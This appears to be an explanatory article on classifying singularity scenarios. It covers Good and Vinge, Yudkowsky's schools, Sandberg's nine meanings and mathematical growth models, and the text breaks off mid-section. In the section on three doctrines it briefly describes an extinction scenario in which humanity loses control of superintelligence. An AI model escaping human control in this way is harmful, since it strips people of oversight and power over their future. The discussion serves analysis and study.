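# How to Map and Classify Singularity Scenarios

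## What singularity scenarios are and why people list them

A singularity scenario describes one way technology could change the human condition very rapidly and radically. In most of these scenarios the technology is artificial intelligence (AI), and the change begins when machines become better than people at intellectual work, including designing machines. The scenarios differ in what sets off the change, how long it takes, who holds power while it happens and what kind of world follows. Since the 1990s several writers have tried to compare and classify them.

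### Good's argument and Vinge's routes

Most of the scenarios rest on an argument by the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, and thought it more likely than not that it would be built in the twentieth century.

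Good's date was wrong, and his reasoning has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine may not produce an explosion, because the gains may shrink. If each round of design added half as much ability as the round before, the total gain would never reach twice the gain of the first round. If each round added at least as much as the last, the total would grow without limit. Good's conclusion requires something like the second case, but his definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee it.

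Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, gave the idea its present name and a timetable. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that entities more intelligent than humans would create still more intelligent ones, and would do it faster each time. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left to run. He also saw several ways of getting there:

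- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which every route except the biological one depends on. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because it starts with a human being, in whom the hardest problems are already solved. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong" superhumanity, which differs in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed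 might not reach a human insight even after a thousand subjective years.

The essay also describes a future without a singularity, in which hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s because engineers cannot automate design work as it grows more complex. People live through what looks like a golden age but is also the end of progress. Vinge described several routes to a singularity but gave this alternative little weight. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because any government that banned the research would only ensure that someone else got there first.

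Later writers share a small vocabulary. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff in which recursive self-improvement makes progress accelerate strongly, though a takeoff could also be gradual. *Superintelligence* is a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Brundage (2015) defines it in much the same way in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name. A *singleton* is a world in which one agent or body, whether a machine or a government, makes the decisions at the highest level. An outcome is *multipolar* if several powerful agents remain and none dominates.

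### Scenarios, forecasts and models

A scenario describes how events could unfold. A forecast adds a date or a probability. A model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually written as equations, that people use to calculate results.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) includes all three. It is a review, from the American policy research organisation RAND, of attempts to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review cites as a forecast a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. Its main example of a takeoff model is by Tom Davidson, who calculated how long a takeoff would last from figures for how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware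 gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. Its example of a scenario is *AI 2027*, a narrative that follows one path from the systems of 2025 through the automation of AI research.

One form can be used to produce another. Running Davidson's model with a single set of inputs gives the outline of one scenario, and assigning probabilities to the inputs gives a forecast. But the forms fail in different ways. Events can show that a forecast was badly calibrated, and measurements can show that a model's inputs are wrong. A scenario that never comes true may still have been useful if it led people to prepare for something they had overlooked.

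This last point is central to the philosopher Max More's case for what he called "scenario learning". In *Singularity and Surge Scenarios*, More (2009) described it as a way to identify the large forces that push the future in different directions, so that people can choose strategies that hold up in more than one future. He insisted that it is not a forecasting method. More was a transhumanist, someone who favours using technology to go beyond human limits, and he did not object to taking the singularity seriously. But he complained that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had described one version of it so successfully that people now discussed only whether they were for or against it.

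More's remedy was a grid of ten scenarios. It has five degrees of change: regression, standstill, linear progress, a "Surge" of exponential but constrained progress, and a Singularity of super-exponential progress. Each degree is split by whether change comes from central direction or from the scattered choices of many people. A standstill, for example, might be a voluntary "Steady State", which More found quite implausible, or a compulsory "Full Stop". Only two of the ten scenarios are singularities. More was most interested in the two Surge scenarios, because slow adoption, organisational inertia, regulation and activist opposition might keep rapid progress from becoming a Singularity, and a debate between believers and scoffers leaves out that possibility.

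Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. More kept scenarios apart from forecasts, while they advise governments to use forecasts as if they were scenarios. They note that defence planners work out a response to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They recommend the same approach for AGI because no one has a track record of predicting it and the estimates change a great deal. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year, and the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They still give the numbers some weight because they think trends in computing power have real predictive value. Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND review, with researchers directing and checking, and the review states that it is not a systematic review. It is more useful as a guide to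 the field than as new evidence.

Under either position, planners still need probabilities. A planner with ten scenarios and one budget has to decide how much to spend on each, and More's grid doesn't help with that. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening knows little about whether a given action would change it.

### Why people make lists of them

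One reason to list scenarios is that people who argue about "the singularity" often mean different things by it. Vinge traced the word to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have meant only that ordinary technical progress was accelerating. Vinge himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) stressed how little anyone can know about what comes afterwards, comparing our understanding to a flatworm's grasp of opera. *Technological Singularity*, by the philosopher Adrià Harillo Pla (2026), first defines the singularity as AI becoming uncontrollable, then adopts a broader definition in which machines or enhanced humans overtake ordinary humans.

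One of these ideas can be true without the others. Machines might overtake people and stay under control, or progress might be extremely fast and still fairly predictable. Evidence against one claim may not count against the others, which is why the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated the believers into three schools. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because the first means what a system can do in a laboratory and the second means changes in the labour market.

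Lists also help with planning, since a plan that suits one scenario may fail in another. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI will require substantial new ideas. "Economic skeptics" doubt that even very capable AI will change the economy quickly. A government that acts on the maximalists' dates may act too early if new ideas prove necessary, but waiting for certainty could leave it unprepared if the maximalists are right. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

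*AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a strategy discussion on the web forum LessWrong, considers a case where work towards one good outcome lowers the odds of another. Some participants favoured open research on "friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are safe for humanity. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that the published results might help someone else build an unfriendly AI sooner. That would leave less time for other routes to a good outcome, such as first raising human intelligence or running scanned human brains as software. A defender of the research conceded that it might raise the danger over any given number of years, but held that it lowered the risk of never solving the problem at all, from about 97 percent to about 95. Those figures are guesses, so the two-point difference means little, but Dai's objection doesn't depend on them. Judging the research only by the scenario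 in which it succeeds leaves out the harm it could do in the others. The discussion also includes a proposal for an organisation attached to no particular plan, which would gather evidence and stand ready to act on it.

Finally, a wide list of scenarios offers some protection against surprise. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, presented four scenarios chosen to mark out extremes of what might happen. Three were based on different futures for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He admitted that the method does not cover every surprise, but hoped it gave more flexibility than "betting the farm on one vision of the future". Two years later he gave a lecture on futures with no singularity, even though, according to Brand in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he opened by declaring that a singularity within a few decades was still the most likely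 outcome. The alternative he thought most likely was a "Wheel of Time", in which, as the Long Now Foundation (2007) summarised it, catastrophes and recoveries of various sizes follow one another.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) argues that even the sharply different futures described by two earlier authors, Alexey Turchin and Spyros Makridakis, cover only a small portion of the plausible ones. This is a judgement that would be hard to test, because the number of plausible futures depends on how finely one divides them. The paper's explanation, that scenario writers use vague terms, is easier to check. Its example is "transformative AI", which writers use for changes of very different sizes. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but left most of the economy unchanged, electricity spread through nearly every industry,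 and the industrial revolution altered the course of population, income and energy use together. An author who calls AI "transformative" without saying which kind of change is meant combines at least three different futures.

Harillo Pla criticises a different kind of narrowness, the habit of presenting the singularity as either paradise or nightmare. He warns of false dichotomies and oversimplification, arranges twelve outcomes compiled by the physicist Max Tegmark into six opposing pairs, and proposes a middle term for each. Between an AI that acts as a protecting god and one that humans keep enslaved, for example, he puts an AI that serves as a spiritual guide. The pairs are weak evidence for a habit of thinking in opposites, since Harillo Pla made them himself, and one of them opposes a libertarian utopia to an egalitarian utopia, which are both versions of paradise. Tegmark's twelve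 outcomes also already go well beyond two. Harillo Pla's suggestion that outcomes could coexist matters more for anyone making a list. A superintelligent system might treat some people as zoo animals and others as its honoured ancestors, or rule one region as a dictator while another lived as a libertarian utopia, and it might change its approach over time. Several entries on a list could then be true at once, and a list of mutually exclusive entries could not represent the result.

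Anyone mapping these scenarios therefore has to decide first whether to classify claims about the singularity, as in Yudkowsky's schools, routes to it, or the worlds that result. The mapmaker then chooses how to divide the scenarios, which may be by the shape of the growth curve, the speed of the takeoff, what drives it, or how far it concentrates power. The scenarios can be arranged as a list, a branching tree, such as Wei Dai's outline, or a set of axes and a table of combinations, such as More's grid. The mapmaker can assign probabilities to the branches or decline to, but has to say which events would count for one branch and against another. Another question is when a group may reasonably concentrate on a single scenario and when it has merely slipped into what the novelist Karl Schroeder calls a default future. The last is how much anyone can learn from the finished map.

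## Choosing what to classify

A map of singularity scenarios can include events ("the first machine more intelligent than any person"), causes ("AI systems that design their successors"), processes ("growth that keeps accelerating"), results ("a world that machines govern") and schools of thought. A school of thought is a set of beliefs about such things, together with the reasons for those beliefs and the people who hold them. If one list mixes all these kinds, readers cannot divide probability among the entries, because a single course of events could make every one of them true.

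In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried, with little success, to get a group of futurists to discuss only Vinge's concept of the singularity. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quotes Hanson's complaint that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. The discussion kept turning into a list of possibilities, and no single view got enough criticism. Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, quotes the message in which Hanson gave up. Hanson had assumed that Vinge's idea was specific enough to hold people's attention, but now thought it meant little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans.

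In his replies to the group, Vinge reduced the idea to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than any past progress. He regarded very rapid change as only a plausible side effect. Nick Bostrom preferred nearly the opposite usage. In *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list message from the late 1990s, he wanted to keep "singularity" for the rapid change itself and call the limit on prediction "the horizon". Either usage would work if everyone in a discussion used it consistently.

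### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) chose to classify beliefs. He gave each of three schools a modest "core claim" and a more ambitious "strong claim".

Advocates of *accelerating change* include Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart. Their core claim is that the coming decades will bring more change than the past ones did, because technology helps to produce more technology, whereas people expect about the same amount. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

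Yudkowsky named only Vinge for the *event horizon* school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will differ in kind from the present once technology improves on human intelligence. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, saying that anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did.

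Yudkowsky put himself and Good in the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that creates greater intelligence forms a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop would work like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. This adds the condition missing from Good's argument, that the gains must not shrink from round to round. The process would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reached physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

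LessWrong still organises its reference entry on the singularity around this division. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from mashing the schools together into what he called "Singularity paste". He argued that the three core claims support each other, but the three strong claims tend to contradict each other.

The core claims support each other, but only weakly. Accelerating technology makes it more likely that someone will build a mind smarter than ours, and a feedback loop would make such minds stranger. But technology could accelerate for centuries without producing a superhuman mind. Researchers could also build one and find that it was no better than they were at improving its design, in which case the world might become very strange without an intelligence explosion.

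### Extending Moore's law to 2099

Numbers make the conflict between the strong claims easier to see. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years and machines take over chip design in 2030. The forecaster counts 69 years, or 34.5 doublings, and predicts that computers in 2099 will be roughly 24 billion times as fast as those of 2030.

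But the designers now run on the chips they design. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an old introduction to the subject, describes an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and completes the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The total stays below four years however many doublings there are, so all 34 are over before 2034. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same contrast with equations, which Anders Sandberg reviews in his survey of singularity models.

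The forecaster could still be right if chips become harder to design. If each doubling needs twice as much thought as the one before, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, and the doubling time stays at two years. Manufacturing matters too. The FAQ's AI has nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky also relies on nanotechnology to bring progress up to transistor speed. If instead building the chip took one of the two years, and no amount of intelligence could shorten that, the doubling time would fall towards one year and stay there. There would be about 67 doublings by 2099, which is faster than Moore's law but not an explosion. So the strong claims of these two schools do conflict, and the choice between them depends on how fast the design work gets harder and how much of the delay is physical.

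The same forecast also conflicts with the strong event horizon claim, because it assumes that superhuman designers will keep wanting faster chips and will succeed in making them. The intelligence explosion claim has the same problem, because predicting that progress will surge until it reaches physical limits means predicting what minds smarter than ours will do.

Absolute unpredictability is the hardest of the three strong claims to defend. A weak chess player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can safely predict that Deep Blue will win. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues similarly that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas we cannot now conceive, and still expect the changes to be profound. It uses this reasoning to combine unpredictability with a call for urgent action.

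Yudkowsky's schools classify arguments better than they classify the people who make them. Vinge himself hardly held the strong claim of the event horizon school. In 1998 he called a mild version, that a superhuman world would be qualitatively less knowable, "still very credible". He said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Even the school's name is doubtful, since a commenter on the LessWrong post *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out that Vinge's 1993 article never mentions event horizons. Vinge also expected a very fast transition, which would place him in the intelligence explosion school too.

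### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* starts from the word "singularity" and collects nine meanings of it from the literature. Of the groups he names, the Singularity Institute was Yudkowsky's organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Extropians were transhumanists who gathered around Max More's magazine *Extropy*. The last column of the table is an addition to Sandberg's list.

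| | Meaning | Proponents | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth in technology, with linked economic and social change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Growth pattern |
| B | Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Gary Flake | Cause |
| C | Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky | Cause |
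| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Event |
| E | Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Vinge | Limit on prediction |
| F | Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Result |
| G | Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | Cause |
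| H | Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops accelerating and starts to slow | Extropians, Theodore Modis | Growth pattern |
| I | Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any | Growth pattern |

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that designs better AI than its staff can, and within a year that AI's successors are running most of the economy in ways nobody foresaw. This scenario includes a superintelligence (D), a feedback loop (C), accelerated growth (A), an outcome outsiders could not predict (E) and a new form of social organisation (F), so someone classifying scenarios carelessly could count it five times.

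One meaning can also apply without another. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate and passes a fixed human level, so superintelligence emerges without acceleration. A complexity disaster can happen without AI. Sandberg tags each growth model he reviews with the letters that apply to it, usually two or three. He also notes that any singularity might be fast or slow, and local to one group or global.

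Sandberg warns that people often combine elements that are likely to occur together but need not. The most damaging example is infinite progress. He knew of one possible believer in it, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory ends with infinite information in a collapsing universe. Yet the word "singularity" has led many people to assume that every version involves a mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

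Kurzweil made a related mistake in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) when he assumed that a limit on prediction implies infinite change. More had offered him three definitions of the singularity: a limit on prediction (a "wall" beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future), a cause (runaway acceleration driven by superintelligent AI) and a growth pattern (a "surge" of very fast but finite change). Kurzweil favoured the surge over the wall because of this assumption, but Vinge had already said that his singularity did not involve anything becoming infinite. Vinge's limit on prediction depends on the distance between our minds and superhuman ones.

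Kurzweil's better argument was that people will enhance themselves as technology advances, so someone will always understand the latest changes. Even so, people who can follow events in 2060 may have been unable to predict them in 2002. Max More had distinguished a horizon with a fixed date from one that moves ahead as we do. Only the fixed horizon belongs on a timeline of events, because the moving one never arrives.

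### Definitions without arguments

Yudkowsky would have removed some of Sandberg's entries from the list. He thought a thesis needs an argument with separate premises and conclusions, which many definitions of the singularity lack. His example was the inflexion point, which the Extropians defined as the time when technological development is fastest. He asked why that moment would be interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it.

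The Extropians did, however, give an argument in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues). They start with a feedback loop in which a new technology such as agriculture supports a larger population, and more brains then find the next technology sooner. They expect growth to slow as technology approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light, so progress must be fastest at some point. They call this point singular because it happens only once in human history.

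That answers half of the objection. The premises support the claim that a fastest moment will exist, but the entry does not explain why it would matter to people living through it, who might not even notice it. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit such a curve to the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925. If LePoire is right, physics has already had its singularity in this sense.

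Two of the other meanings, the emergence of superintelligence (D) and infinite progress (I), describe something that could happen without giving any reason to expect it. They would be poor entries on a map of beliefs, because there is no argument to examine. For a map of events, though, this can be an advantage. People who disagree about whether and why superintelligence will emerge can still agree on what would count as its emergence, and they need that agreement before they can compare dates or probabilities.

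### Three doctrines about the outcome

Most of the schools in the earlier lists differ over how the change will happen. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), sort experts by the outcome they expect. The authors work at ControlAI, a campaign group, and at Conjecture, an AI company. From published statements they identify three doctrines:

- *Dominance*: the first actor to build superintelligence gains an overwhelming advantage. Automated research keeps widening its lead, and new military technology lets it neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply.
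- *Extinction*: humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out, or permanently loses its power over the future.
- *Replacement*: AI takes over some or nearly all of the work people do, but separate states survive, and so does an economy in which people take part at least as owners and consumers.

The camps differ mainly on whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the present political and economic order, and whether its operators could control an AI that powerful. The replacement camp thinks AI won't become that powerful. The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether anyone will solve the control problem in time. A map of takeoffs could group these two camps together, even though the first has a reason to win the race and the second has a reason to stop it.

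That difference is the best argument for mapping beliefs. Amadori and colleagues point out that a country whose leaders believe in dominance might take extreme measures to keep others from developing advanced AI, while a country whose leaders expect replacement would find those measures unnecessary and provocative. The two countries could come into conflict even if both were wrong about AI.

The doctrines work less well for classifying individuals. The paper names Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun as experts who fit fairly cleanly, but acknowledges that the boundaries are porous and many experts hedge. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears under all three doctrines. The paper cites his essay on export controls for dominance, lists his 10 to 25 percent estimate of catastrophe (which includes deliberate misuse) under extinction, and treats his essay on the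 benefits of AI as an example of replacement. A person can consistently give some weight to each outcome, but a scheme that assigns each person to a single doctrine cannot record this.

The replacement doctrine also has two definitions. *Three main views on the future of AI*, a forum post that summarises the paper, defines it by a process, and says its adherents think that progress will soon plateau and that superintelligence is not near. The paper defines it by a result, and says only that adherents typically expect slower progress. It includes Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who both predicted dramatic advances within a few years.

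A reader of the post doubted that the list was complete. Some people expect humans to merge with AI, the reader wrote, and others expect superintelligence with non-human values benign enough to leave people a reasonable future. The objection seems right, because both groups expect superintelligence without a single human victor or extinction. So does anyone who expects several rival powers to build it and keep it under control.

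### Which school was right?

In July 2022, the LessWrong user Noosphere89 tried to settle the older dispute in *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* The post covers Yudkowsky's three schools and adds two with no singularity as a "control group". In one, the world stays rich but stops growing. In the other, which comes from the writer Anatoly Karlin, technology stalls while the population outgrows the industrial economy. Noosphere89 concluded that accelerating change and the event horizon had been the most accurate, that the intelligence explosion was "interestingly wrong", and that both versions of no singularity had failed, though they had been fairly reasonable beliefs in the 2000s.

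Noosphere89 argued for accelerating change on the grounds that AI's victory over professional Go players brought in billions of dollars of stable private investment, and growing computing power then produced fairly continuous progress. Noosphere89 accepted that larger models had suddenly gained abilities that smaller ones lacked. But each jump only made a new task possible, usually at a passable level, and did not set off further jumps. Noosphere89 also cited Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. Given this limit, a slightly superhuman AI would need years to acquire the extra energy and hardware required to become much more intelligent.

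One commenter called this a skyscraper of dubious assumptions. The commenter argued that physical limits are so far above present computers that even a small part of the remaining room could transform the economy, and that an explosion that took a week instead of a day would still be an explosion. Noosphere89 replied that the commenter's figures were for quantum computers and that the limit for ordinary ones is about 35 orders of magnitude lower. That reduces the remaining room but does not show that it is too small. Another objection was that the relation between computing power and ability is specific to one method of machine learning, and an AI might improve itself by designing a more efficient method.

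The most damaging objection to the verdict is that no singularity had happened yet, so it was too early for a retrospective. Another commenter added that the threshold that matters is when AI no longer needs human researchers to improve itself, and that no publicly known model had reached it. The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is that if technology creates minds smarter than the smartest humans, a feedback loop follows. Because this claim is conditional, smooth progress before such minds exist cannot refute it.

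Sandberg had already seen this difficulty with historical growth data, which he thought could probably neither support nor refute the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon. Noosphere89 argued for the event horizon by analogy, saying that chimpanzees cannot understand what people do even though a human brain is only about three times the size of theirs. This may be a reason to expect that we would fail to understand a superhuman AI, but nobody had observed such a failure by 2022.

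## Sorting scenarios by the shape of growth

Several of the meanings Sandberg collected describe a growth curve, which is the easiest part of a scenario to state exactly. If A is some measure of AI capability and t is time, then dA/dt is the capability gained per unit of time. When AI helps build better AI, this rate depends on A, and how it depends on A determines the shape of the curve.

### The main classes of growth

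Economists usually write the dependence as a power:

dA/dt = kA^r

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord takes this equation as his starting point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The constant k scales the rate of progress, and the exponent r describes the returns, since doubling A multiplies that rate by 2^r. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the rate and A grows in a straight line. If r is 1/2, A grows with the square of time. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, following A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value, and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

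If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Solving the equation gives the date on which A becomes infinite:

t* = 1 / (k(r − 1)A₀^(r−1))

This is singular growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives the same expression as an upper bound. If progress is always at least as fast as kA^r with r above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than t*. Capability never becomes infinite if r is 1 or less and k stays bounded.

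Singular growth can have a distant end date. Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year, so that k is 0.1. The end date is then 10 years away if r = 2, 100 years away if r = 1.1, and 1,000 years away if r = 1.01.

None of these curves levels off. Even when r is well below 1, A eventually passes any level you care to name, so diminishing returns in this sense do not amount to a ceiling. The logistic equation adds one:

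dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, the inflexion point that the Extropians called a singularity. It then slows until A levels off at K. Scenarios that follow this curve belong to the saturating class. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also describes a different kind of ceiling, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". AI systems might keep improving while the problems they must solve to become more intelligent get harder even faster.

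A singular curve can level off too. Ord suggests subtracting a damping term that starts out tiny and eventually dominates. He says silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could each reach their limit long before AI reached the limits of intelligence. A scenario that ends with a nearly omniscient machine therefore needs an argument that the limit is that high, as well as one for the explosion.

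The remaining class lies between exponential and singular growth. Ord's example is

dA/dt = kA log A

If u is the natural logarithm of A, the equation becomes du/dt = ku. So u grows exponentially and A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but still finite on every date. Squaring the logarithm in the original equation gives du/dt = ku², which is the power law with r = 2, and the curve becomes singular. The range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, but Ord thinks growth could fall within it, for instance if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number because researchers learn a little from each other.

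In the following table, each law starts at A = 1 with k = 0.1, so all of them initially grow at about 10 percent a year.

| Law | Class | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, K = 10 | Saturating | 1.55 | 2.15 | 9.4 |
| r = 1/2 | Slower than exponential | 1.56 | 2.10 | 12.3 |
| r = 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 148 |
| kA(1 + log A) | Faster than exponential, no end date | 1.91 | 4.30 | about 10^64 |
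| r = 2 | Singular | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite at year 10 |

The five values differ enormously by year 50, but in year 5 they all lie between 1.55 and 2. Someone with five years of slightly noisy measurements could hardly tell a curve that will level off from one that will blow up five years later.

### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a model of what happens once machines can do research about as well as people. As Sandberg presents it, C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting both humans and AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI, and a is a constant:

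dC/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = aC

Money buys machine researchers, and more of them if computing is cheap. A larger community in turn makes computing cheaper faster. Sandberg sets a to (log 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first. Combining the equations gives

dC/dt = a(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the C² term dominates and the model behaves like the power law with r = 2. It therefore has a singularity for any positive R, however small. Sandberg's printed dates are slightly later than the ones that follow from integrating the equation directly:

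| R | Printed date (years) | Direct integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

A step-by-step simulation would produce a gap like this because it lags a little behind a steepening curve. Even with the gap, the date depends little on money. With R = 1, spending at first adds as many machine researchers each year as there were people in the original community. With R = 0.01, it at first adds 1 percent of that number each year, yet the singularity takes less than five times as long to arrive. In that slow case, the community takes about 15 years to double, then a little over six more to become infinite.

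This model measures time from the point when machines reach roughly human ability, so it gives no calendar date. Solomonoff also left out diminishing returns, so a community of a given size always improves computers at the same percentage rate, however advanced they already are.

Hans Moravec tried a wider range of assumptions. He supposed that computer speed grows as e^X, where X is the world's knowledge. If humans do all the research at a steady pace, X grows linearly and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, dX/dt equals e^X and the curve reaches a singularity. If both do research, growth looks like Moore's law for a long time before reaching a singularity. Moravec came to think e^X was far too optimistic, but Sandberg reports that he still found singularities after considerably weakening the link between knowledge and speed.

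Kurzweil preferred a model with doubly exponential growth and no mathematical singularity. In his equations, knowledge grows in proportion to its own size multiplied by the available computing resources, which grow exponentially and independently of knowledge. Sandberg objects that resources should depend on knowledge too, and that any such feedback would produce a singularity. The second claim is too strong, because if resources grew only with the logarithm of knowledge, the equation would be A log A again, and knowledge would not become infinite in finite time.

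Kurzweil made roughly this argument in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge. He thought a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value rises as n log n. He also ruled out faster growth, arguing that a finite world cannot contain infinite knowledge. That is a poor reason to reject a model, since a singular curve could describe decades of progress accurately before something outside the equation interrupted it. Sandberg points out that theories of gravity also contain singularities, and that physicists take them as signs of where a theory stops applying.

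### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson found a different pattern in estimates of total world output over the last two million years. According to Sandberg, three exponential modes fit the data well, each with a roughly steady growth rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each change to a faster mode took less time than output had taken to double in the old one.

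Farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and industry by about 140. If another growth mode brought a jump of similar size, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson's case that another jump is possible does not depend on AI. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next transition would come this century. But two completed jumps are very weak evidence for the size or timing of a third.

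The main alternative is a hyperbola, the singular curve that the power law gives when r is above 1. The economist Michael Kremer explained how history could produce one. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so the population grows at a rate proportional to its square. Various researchers found that a hyperbola fitted world population well, but the fit failed after about 1970. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to his output data and found that it fitted worse than the modes.

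If growth is hyperbolic, its rate rises visibly for a long time before the singularity. Under Hanson's pattern, the rate stays flat until the jump begins, so steady economic growth today would not be evidence that a transformation is far off.

Hanson's pattern also shows that exponential growth can be revolutionary. In a separate model of an economy with machine workers, he found doubling times of months without assuming that faster economic growth would speed up technical progress. Growth is this fast because factories can build more workers to meet demand instead of waiting for people to grow up.

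### Feedback rounds and generation time

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous. But developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord argues that this delay changes which classes are likely.

He starts by replacing the continuous equation with rounds. If Aₙ is capability after n rounds, then

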